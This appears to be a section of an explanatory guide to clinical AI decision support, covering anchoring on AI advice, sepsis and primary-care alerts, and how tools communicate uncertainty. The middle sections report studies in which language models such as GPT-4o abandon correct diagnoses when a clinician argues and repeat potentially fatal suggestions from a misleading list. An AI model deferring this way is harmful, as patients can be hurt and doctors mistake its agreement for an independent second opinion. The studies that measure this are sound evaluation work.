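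| | Serial use, specialists | Concurrent use, specialists | Concurrent use, residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 47.6–56.1% | 45.1–59.8% | 48.8–62.2% |
| Correlation with PULSE's first diagnosis | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.60 | 0.39–0.75 |

Accuracy was similar, but the doctors who had first diagnosed the cases alone gave final diagnoses closer to PULSE's. We would expect the reverse if early advice were the main cause of over-reliance. Perhaps doctors who have already written down a diagnosis feel obliged to settle any disagreement with the output, while those who see it from the start can treat it as one more piece of information. Each group had three to five people, so the difference may also reflect the individuals. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that writing down a diagnosis first is enough to keep a doctor's judgement independent.

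### Measuring anchoring as the weight of advice

When a judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far advice pulls it. If I is the clinician's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate, the weight of advice is

(F − I) / (A − I)

A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the clinician adopted it completely. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, an AI's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist then settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5.

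In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without help and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a ten-second time limit. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because 25% is the minimum for one type of DNA test. In the example above, if the true figure were 20%, the AI would have moved the pathologist from a correct judgement to an incorrect one.

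This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%. In another 29, experts switched from an incorrect judgement to a correct one after correct advice. The AI therefore seems to have done slightly more harm than good at the 25% line, even though it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice. But it may also overstate the AI's effect, because nobody repeated the task without AI, and some experts would probably have crossed the 25% threshold on a second look anyway.

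The basic formula has no value when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it can give results below 0 or above 1. Rosbach and colleagues therefore mainly used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

On this measure, the average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. But when wrong advice did overturn one, the experts' estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. That comparison is based on only 19 assessments in each condition.

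Giving advice a weight of about 0.5 is sensible if the advice and the clinician's own estimate are independent and equally accurate, because it roughly averages the two. But clinicians may also give weight to advice that doesn't deserve it. The experts gave poor advice less weight than good advice, but did not disregard it.

The experts saw the AI's estimate while making their second judgement, so the experiment can't show whether holding it back would have reduced the anchoring. To find out, a hospital could collect clinicians' initial estimates, show the advice at different points and compare how much weight clinicians give it. The same formula works for the probability of a diagnosis. If a doctor puts pulmonary embolism at 30%, the tool estimates 70% and the doctor moves to 60%, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75.

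### When the doctor's opinion changes the model's

Asking for the doctor's view first creates a different problem, because a language model may adopt that view. In the AI-second workflow, GPT-4 received the doctor's answers together with the case and was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them.

Everett and colleagues tested whether giving the model a doctor's answers changed its output, using 29 attempts from each workflow. The model's list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time without the doctor's answers and 48% of the time with them. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The sample came from only two cases, but the change in the diagnoses is too large to be due to chance. To a doctor reading the output, the agreement would look like an independent second opinion.

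*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing a clinician's judgement affects a model's accuracy. The study used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model diagnosed each case alone, then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. One version of the list included the correct diagnosis, and a misleading version left it out.

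On average, the good list raised the models' chance of including the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading list lowered it by 5.4 points. The drop with the misleading list was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points with reasoning switched off and between 1.7 and 4.4 with it on.

On these averages, sharing the clinician's list would improve the model's accuracy if that list was right more than about 21% of the time. But this calculation overstates the benefit of sharing. A doctor who has already listed the correct diagnosis gains little when the model repeats it, and Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the model was repeating the diagnosis or reasoning better. The loss of accuracy affects doctors who have missed the diagnosis, who most need an independent answer.

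Repetition might help a doctor who had ranked the correct diagnosis too low, because the good list also made every model more likely to put that diagnosis first.

Models also repeated the misleading clinician's dangerous suggestions. Expert clinicians had rated the suggested next steps by how much harm they could do. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

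Arguing with a model after it has answered is not a reliable check either. When GPT-4o had the wrong diagnosis and a clinician argued for the right one, it switched every time. It also switched 97% of the time when it had the right diagnosis and a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, so eventual agreement from a model like GPT-4o is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched less often in both cases, accepting about 27% of the corrections and giving up a correct diagnosis about 6% of the time.

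### Keeping the two opinions separate

A tool can still ask for the doctor's diagnosis first, as long as the model doesn't receive it before giving its own. The software can run the model on the case alone, save the answer, ask the doctor for a diagnosis and then show both. A separate request can then ask the model to compare them. None of these trials tested this arrangement, but it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction to ignore a diagnosis already in its input.

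The model can also infer the doctor's opinion from the case, since a referral letter may name a suspected disease and the doctor may choose which findings to enter. A builder could remove suspected diagnoses from the notes before the model reads them, and take test results directly from the record.

Sometimes a model has to be given the clinician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues found that wording can reduce the harm when that opinion is misleading. GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 65.1% of runs when given a misleading list of diagnoses, compared with 75.5% when given no list. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident closed this gap and preserved the benefit of a good list, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal suggestions from the misleading list.

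Running the model repeatedly worked better against potentially fatal steps. When the researchers kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated fell from 32% to 5%, while about 73% of the helpful steps remained. Running a model 20 times costs more, so a hospital might reserve this method for decisions that could seriously harm a patient.

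### Choosing an order for each task

No trial here varied both timing and format, but the results suggest that a broad list and a single recommendation should be shown at different times. A list is most useful at the start of a consultation, when the doctor can still ask about the diseases on it. It should include the dangerous possibilities and, at this stage, probably shouldn't single out one diagnosis.

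Showing the list early seems to add little time to a consultation. In the London simulation, consultations lasted 14.4 minutes with the tool and 13.7 without it. The difference of about 40 seconds may be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 17 seconds shorter to 100 seconds longer. Entering the data into Isabel and getting the list takes less than a minute, according to *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the protocol for DDX-BRO.

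The AI should probably withhold a single diagnosis or numerical estimate until the clinician has made a judgement, especially when all the evidence is already on the screen. For a pathologist looking at a fixed image, early advice can't prompt further questions to the patient, and it may pull the pathologist's estimate towards a wrong number. The case for waiting is weaker for inexperienced doctors facing rare diseases. The residents in Huang's study did well with advice from the start, and their own first diagnosis would often have been wrong.

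Showing the output after the clinician's own judgement takes longer. In the US trial, doctors spent an average of 688 seconds per case when the AI came second and 631 when it came first. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, which raised the AI-second average to 723 seconds. An extra 57 to 92 seconds per patient would add 19 to 31 minutes to a shift with 20 patients. Doctors in the trial had to write out several diagnoses with evidence for and against each, so a tool that asked only for the leading diagnosis would probably take less time.

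A hospital could also ask for the doctor's view only when a wrong diagnosis would do serious harm and the patient is stable enough to wait. In an emergency, the tool should immediately show the must-not-miss diagnoses and the next step, even if it has to interrupt the doctor with an alert.

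## Deciding when to interrupt with an alert

An alert names one problem, and the doctor has to stop and deal with it. The interruption is worthwhile when a patient is in danger and nobody has noticed. But few patients are in that position at any moment, so most alerts will be false alarms even if the system is accurate.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a condition that 20 of them have. An alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% goes off for 16 of the 20 ill patients and for 98 of the 980 others. Only 14% of the alerts are right, a figure called the positive predictive value (PPV). If a share π of patients have the condition,

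PPV = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)]

The hospital can make the alert stricter, which lowers its sensitivity and raises its specificity.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Ill patients flagged | Ill patients missed | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| 65% and 97% | 13 | 7 | about 29 | 31% |

The stricter setting misses three more ill patients and avoids about 69 false alerts, or 23 for each extra patient missed. As with a treatment threshold, the better choice depends on how much harm a missed patient does compared with a false alert.

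These counts assume that doctors act on every alert. If they act on half of the alerts at the looser setting and 70% at the stricter one, the stricter setting helps about nine ill patients and the looser one helps eight. The stricter setting helps more patients whenever it makes doctors more than about 1.23 times as likely to act on an alert (16 divided by 13).

The PPV also depends on how common the condition is. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had it, the looser alert would be right 47% of the time. An alert that works well in intensive care can therefore be a nuisance in a general clinic.

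### Drug warnings and override rates

Doctors override many of the drug warnings they see, and many of those overrides are correct. The patient may have taken two interacting drugs together safely for years, or the doctor may know about the risk and plan to monitor it with blood tests. A high override rate alone therefore can't show alert fatigue, though hospitals often treat it as a sign of it.

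The override rate doesn't show whether doctors are overriding the right drug warnings, so someone has to review the cases. Suppose software raises 100 warnings, ten of which concern a real danger. If doctors act on those ten and override the rest, the override rate is 90% and they have made no mistakes. If they act on ten harmless warnings instead, the rate is still 90%, but they have overridden every dangerous one.

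Drug warnings can also improve prescribing even if doctors dismiss most of them. Born, Schwarz and colleagues reviewed 83 studies in *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*. All 11 studies of automatic alerts about a drug or dose reported an improvement, such as fewer unsuitable drugs for elderly patients. Alerts that questioned an order for a scan helped in 16 of 17 studies. But only six of 18 alerts helped when they appeared before the doctor had reached a diagnosis. At that stage, information that doctors looked up for themselves helped in eight of nine studies.

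Born and colleagues think doctors don't respond to early alerts because they have too much information to absorb at that stage. Doctors may also respond more to alerts about an order because these concern a decision they are making at that moment. The number of actions an alert calls for may matter too. Three of the six successful early alerts called for one action, such as a blood culture, while several unsuccessful ones called for many tests and consultations at once.

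The comparison is also somewhat biased against early alerts, because seven of the 12 unsuccessful ones were judged on outcomes such as deaths, hospital admissions and length of stay, which are much harder to change than a prescription.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill quickly, and early treatment saves lives, so it seems well suited to an alert. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

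In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital patients. At a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and all but 183 of those with sepsis had already received timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

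One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by starting treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

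Other hospitals also found the model less accurate than Epic had reported. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 0.65 across 11 sites. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

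Epic responded, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. Epic had released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

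| Health system | Score needed for an alert | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The score needed for an alert also varied so much between hospitals that one hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

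The new version was better than the original at every site. At the same sensitivity, the original's PPV was 7% to 14%. The new version's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis), so they could have given the doctor new information.

Sensitivity was lower in practice than the 60% suggests. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alert could catch only about 42% of the total.

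The number of alerts per case of sepsis depends on how soon after an alert the sepsis must begin for the case to count. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours, but only four to eight if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. A hospital comparing two products therefore needs figures for the same time window.

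Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first one greatly reduced the number of alerts but can't make the first alert more accurate. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

### TREWS and later sepsis alerts

TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), from Johns Hopkins, has better evidence of benefit. At one community hospital, it replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS covering more than 590,000 patient encounters in 2022. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when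 they did not.

The study didn't randomize which alerts clinicians acted on, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference. Clinicians may respond faster when a patient has typical symptoms or the ward is quiet, and these patients may do better anyway. The result supports responding quickly to sepsis, but it doesn't show how many patients would have died without TREWS.

The accuracy of TREWS doesn't seem to explain its success either. *Transforming sepsis management* puts the system's PPV at about 27%, close to that of Epic's second version at its best sites. The 2026 commentary gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, but notes that the two systems differed in many other ways.

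A randomised trial in Thailand gives stronger evidence that a sepsis alert can change treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% under standard care.

Newer systems may reduce false alarms a little. In an early pilot, COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to a conventional sepsis model, had a sensitivity of 68% to 72% and a PPV of 32% to 36%, so about two in three of its alerts were false.

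### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an alert system that covers all of primary care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and work under supervision for a fourth. In the first version of the tool, AI Consult, clinical officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Since January 2025, the tool has checked their notes automatically.

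Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the notes so far and returns one of three colours:

- **Green:** A tick appears, and the clinician need not do anything.
- **Yellow:** A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
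- **Red:** A pop-up appears, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Penda had to change many details after trying the tool in its clinics. It first planned for the tool to check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the rule for history but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

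Korom and colleagues randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool and compared 39,849 visits. Independent doctors then looked for errors in a sample of the notes. The error rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
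| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the tool prompted clinicians to write more and the reviewers saw only the notes. The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the authors work there. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it.

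### How coaching changed the response to alerts

The pop-ups had little effect at first. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one section was still red. The tool also ran unseen for the clinicians without access, so Penda could compare the two groups. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both, even though Penda's own review found that the red alerts were generally sound.

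Penda then asked respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid problems before any alert appeared. The share of visits with a red result on the first check of any section fell from 45% to 35%.

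The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% before the coaching and 12.7% during it. Coaching probably contributed, but Penda had also made the tool faster and improved its instructions by then, so the study can't separate these effects. A target like this may also lead clinicians to clear red alerts by adding a sentence to the notes without doing anything more for the patient.

The colours reflected the quality of care imperfectly. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final colour for diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. A clinician who took a green tick as approval could therefore make an omission error by leaving a wrong or incomplete diagnosis uncorrected. For the choice of tests, errors were about equally common in all three colours, so those alerts gave clinicians almost no useful information.

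### The randomised trial of AI Consult

A larger question is whether patients recovered more often with AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had it (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%).

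After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could give the false impression that fewer patients in the AI group had treatment failures.

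The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

The tool improved the records, and reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had used it. One clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, said that a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and she heard signs of a defect that a specialist later confirmed. She found the tool's advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

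The trial also shows why a hospital should review responses to alerts instead of only counting overrides. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, an override rate of 23%. But the experts considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Even if all 232 overrides were among them, at least 484 came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Many had presumably acted on one part of a sound recommendation and left out another.

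Agweyu and colleagues offered clinicians no incentives to follow the alerts. Coaching like Penda's might have produced a larger benefit, but this trial can't show whether it would.

### Tools that wait for the doctor

A tool that never interrupts causes no alert fatigue, but doctors may stop opening it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, for four weeks in a hospital emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the study included 1,138 patients in two units, one with the tool and one without. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30%. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

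Each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of the patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight. Doctors would use it least when they were most tired and perhaps most likely to make a mistake.

Yesil attributes the overall decline in use to tiredness during shifts, but that can't explain why use fell from week to week unless the shifts also got longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients it was useful for. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that doctors were selective.

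MARS-ED, a randomised trial in Maastricht, tested RISKINDEX, a tool that uses age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of dying within 31 days. Under the trial's protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, the study team presented the score to the doctor, so the doctor didn't have to remember to open the tool.

According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the score predicted deaths better than the doctors did, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for their answers to three questions about the patient. The score was higher than the doctor expected in about 27% of cases, so it often gave them new information, but it changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients.

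By the time the doctors saw the score, they had already made a preliminary plan and may have been less willing to change it. They also couldn't tell from the score what to do. A high risk of death could come from sepsis, a bleed or advanced cancer, each of which needs different care, and for some patients nothing would lower the risk. Showing such a score in a pop-up would make it harder to ignore without making it more useful.

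### What should interrupt and what should stay in the record

An alert is worth showing if its expected benefit is greater than the cost of the interruption. Let v be the PPV, u the share of correct alerts that tell the clinician something they are not already acting on, and r the chance that they respond. If a response to such an alert brings a benefit G and each interruption costs C, the tool should interrupt when

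v·u·r·G > C

For the original Epic model at Michigan, v·u was 183 out of 6,971, or 2.6%. Even if doctors had responded every time, the benefit of treating one patient sooner would have had to outweigh 38 interruptions. Early treatment for sepsis might well be worth 38 minutes of a doctor's time, but C also includes the harm done when a doctor who has seen 37 false alarms ignores the next alert, which may be about a different patient and a different danger.

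The formula suggests displaying different findings in different ways.

| Finding | How to show it | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious danger, with one clear action that nobody has taken | Pop-up | The person who can act immediately |
| A possible gap in care that can wait a few minutes | Marker that opens with a click | The treating clinician |
| Raised risk with no obvious action | Watchlist | A nurse or team that reviews it regularly |
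| Several possible diagnoses | List in the record | The treating clinician |
| A problem that staff are already treating | No new alert | |

For the man with chest pain, a pop-up is justified if the doctor orders a blood thinner before the scan, because the danger is serious and the alert can recommend one action, scanning first. Otherwise, aortic dissection should stay on the list without a pop-up. Software for such time-critical decisions also faces stricter regulation in the US.

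An alert should appear while the doctor is making the decision it concerns. A drug warning, for example, should appear while the doctor is ordering the drug, before the patient hears the plan or reaches the pharmacy. Alerts should also include requests for as few actions as possible, because alerts with many requests have done poorly in emergency departments.

Someone other than the doctor can check less certain alerts first. Wong and colleagues suggest that bedside nurses or team meetings could separate true sepsis alerts from false ones. If a nurse could rule out three-quarters of the false alerts in the 1,000-patient example without dismissing any true ones, the doctor would receive about 41 alerts instead of 114, and 39% would be right. The nurse would still have to check all 114, so the hospital has to allow time for this.

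Rules for silencing alerts also need an exception for patients who get worse. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert at noon and the software stays silent until eight in the evening, it could miss a patient who deteriorates at three. The alert should return if the score rises substantially or a new danger sign appears, but not if the evidence is unchanged. Penda's engineers found a related fault during testing, in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of unfinished notes and produce another red alert.

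### What to monitor after launch

A hospital can start by running the alerts without showing them to staff, as Penda did for half of its clinicians. It can then count how many alerts staff would get and check how many would be right, before anyone has learned to ignore them. Hiding the alerts from some clinicians or wards for longer also provides a comparison group.

After launch, the hospital should track these rates separately for each type of alert and each department:

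- **Volume:** the number of alerts per clinician per shift
- **PPV:** the share of alerts that were right
- **Missed cases:** the share of patients with the condition for whom no alert appeared in time
- **New information:** the share of correct alerts that came before staff had begun to act
- **Response:** how often and how quickly clinicians did what the alert recommended
- **Wrong responses:** the share of overrides, and of accepted alerts, that reviewers judge to be mistakes

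Missed cases are easy to overlook because they leave no alert to review. To find them, the hospital has to start with patients who turned out to have the condition and check whether the tool flagged them.

Reviewing a random sample of responses is enough to find large problems. If reviewers judge ten of 100 overrides to be wrong, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 17%. Comparing response rates early and late in a shift would show whether tired clinicians respond less often, as they did with SHAKED. If accuracy stays the same while the response rate falls, alert fatigue is a likely cause.

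The hospital should also be willing to remove alerts. For example, it would make little sense to coach clinicians to follow Penda's alerts about which tests to order. Penda could keep its alerts about diagnosis and treatment and either rewrite the rules for the test alerts or switch them off.

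## Communicating uncertainty to clinicians

Whether a diagnosis appears in a pop-up or on a list, the doctor has to decide how far to trust it. For the patient with chest pain, "probably pulmonary embolism" is not enough. The doctor also needs to know:

- how likely each diagnosis is
- which findings count for and against it
- which data are missing
- which result would change the order of the list
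- how often the tool has been right about similar patients

### Uncertainty about the patient and about the model

Before the scan, the tool gives aortic dissection a probability of 20%. The scan can lower that to 2% or raise it to about 90%. When a test can reduce uncertainty this much, the most useful way to communicate the uncertainty is to name the test.

Now suppose the patient is 25 and has an inherited disorder that weakens the aorta, and the developers tested the tool mainly on people over 50. A scan could still settle his diagnosis, but until then the doctor has little reason to believe the tool's 20% estimate. No test on this patient can show how far off the estimate is, because that takes the outcomes of similar patients. The tool should display a warning that it has little data on such patients, and the doctor should rely more on a colleague's opinion than on the percentages.

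A label such as "medium confidence" doesn't show whether the tool is unreliable or the diagnosis is uncertain. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives an embolism a 70% probability, the tool is reliable but the diagnosis is still uncertain.

Showing the tool's track record as counts helps clinicians see how much evidence there is. An accuracy of 70% is very uncertain if it comes from 14 correct diagnoses out of 20, while 140 out of 200 narrows the true rate to between 63% and 76%. The width of that range matters when the doctor has time to get more information. When the doctor has to decide immediately whether to treat, the expected value depends only on the best estimate.

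### Numbers and words

A 2022 review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, concludes that numbers are the ideal format for the probability of a specific outcome, because they are precise and people can use them in further calculations. A doctor can compare 20% with a treatment threshold but can't do the same with "possible".

Many doctors still prefer words to numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* cites a survey in which only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests with patients. But readers disagree about what the words mean. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, "likely" may mean a chance of at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific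 Assessments* reviewed this research and found that people tend to underestimate the probabilities behind words like "very likely" and overestimate those behind words like "very unlikely".

Even when a probability term is defined, its range can be too wide to guide treatment. On the scale that US intelligence agencies use, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. In the chest-pain example, blood thinners are the better choice only when the probability of dissection is below about 12%. "Dissection is very unlikely" could therefore describe a patient who should get blood thinners or one whom they would probably harm.

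If a tool uses words to express probability, it should show the number beside them. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested ways of doing this with 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time when the range was in brackets after the word, and 32% of the time with no guide. Putting the ranges behind a link or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer did not help much. EFSA likewise reports that giving readers a conversion table only slightly reduces the inconsistency in their interpretations.

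Natural frequencies are counts of people, such as "7 in 10 such patients". In 1998 the psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer published an experiment in which 48 physicians had to work out the probability of a disease from a test result. They got it right 46% of the time from natural frequencies and 10% of the time from percentages. But a diagnostic tool has already done that calculation, so the experiment doesn't show that doctors understand "7 in 10" better than "70%". Another advantage of frequencies is that the builder has to specify which patients the "7 in 10" refers to.

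The evidence is mixed on how showing ranges affects confidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who plan nurses' shifts felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast showed its uncertainty, whereas earlier studies in other fields had found that ranges raised confidence. Lower confidence is not necessarily bad, since the planners' confidence had no significant relationship with how well they did the task.

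### Radiology's certainty scales

Radiologists have for decades had to communicate uncertainty in reports that other doctors act on. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) lists 42 common hedging phrases from one collection of reports. In *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer centre, 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians ranked such terms by certainty. Agreement was low within both groups (kappa 0.10 to 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Radiologists therefore can't assume that even other radiologists will understand their terms as intended.

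One remedy is to allow only a few terms and define each one. David Panicek and Hedvig Hricak of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center proposed a widely cited five-level scale.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | More than 90% |
| Suspicious for, or probable | 75% |
| Possible | 50% |
| Less likely | 25% |
| Unlikely | Less than 10% |

In *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, a panel of specialists adapted and translated guidance, and more than 80% of the panel approved each core component. This shows that experts can agree on a scale, but it doesn't show that doctors who read the reports make better decisions.

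BI-RADS, the scale for breast imaging, also links each category to an action. "Probably benign" means a chance of cancer of no more than 2%, and the usual advice is another scan in a few months. Above 2%, the usual advice is a biopsy. A diagnostic tool could likewise set its boundaries where the recommended action changes, such as at 12% for dissection in the chest-pain example. A category of "less than 10%" is too broad for a must-not-miss diagnosis, since 9% and 0.1% may call for different tests.

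### A trial of traffic-light colours

The traffic-light ratings mentioned earlier come from the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could open a panel with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

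One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour.

According to the trial's registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave the recommendation a confidence rating, and the average rating determined the colour. The last column of the table is illustrative and uses an assumed baseline accuracy of 80% for ChatGPT.

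| Colour | Rule | Example of an average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's baseline accuracy | 75% |
| Orange | Above the baseline but below 100% | 90% |
| Green | 100% | 100% |

Green was deliberately hard to get, and a standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when green appeared. All the physicians had at least ten hours of training in using language models, and they had about 75 minutes for the six cases. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers much as in Qazi's 2025 trial.

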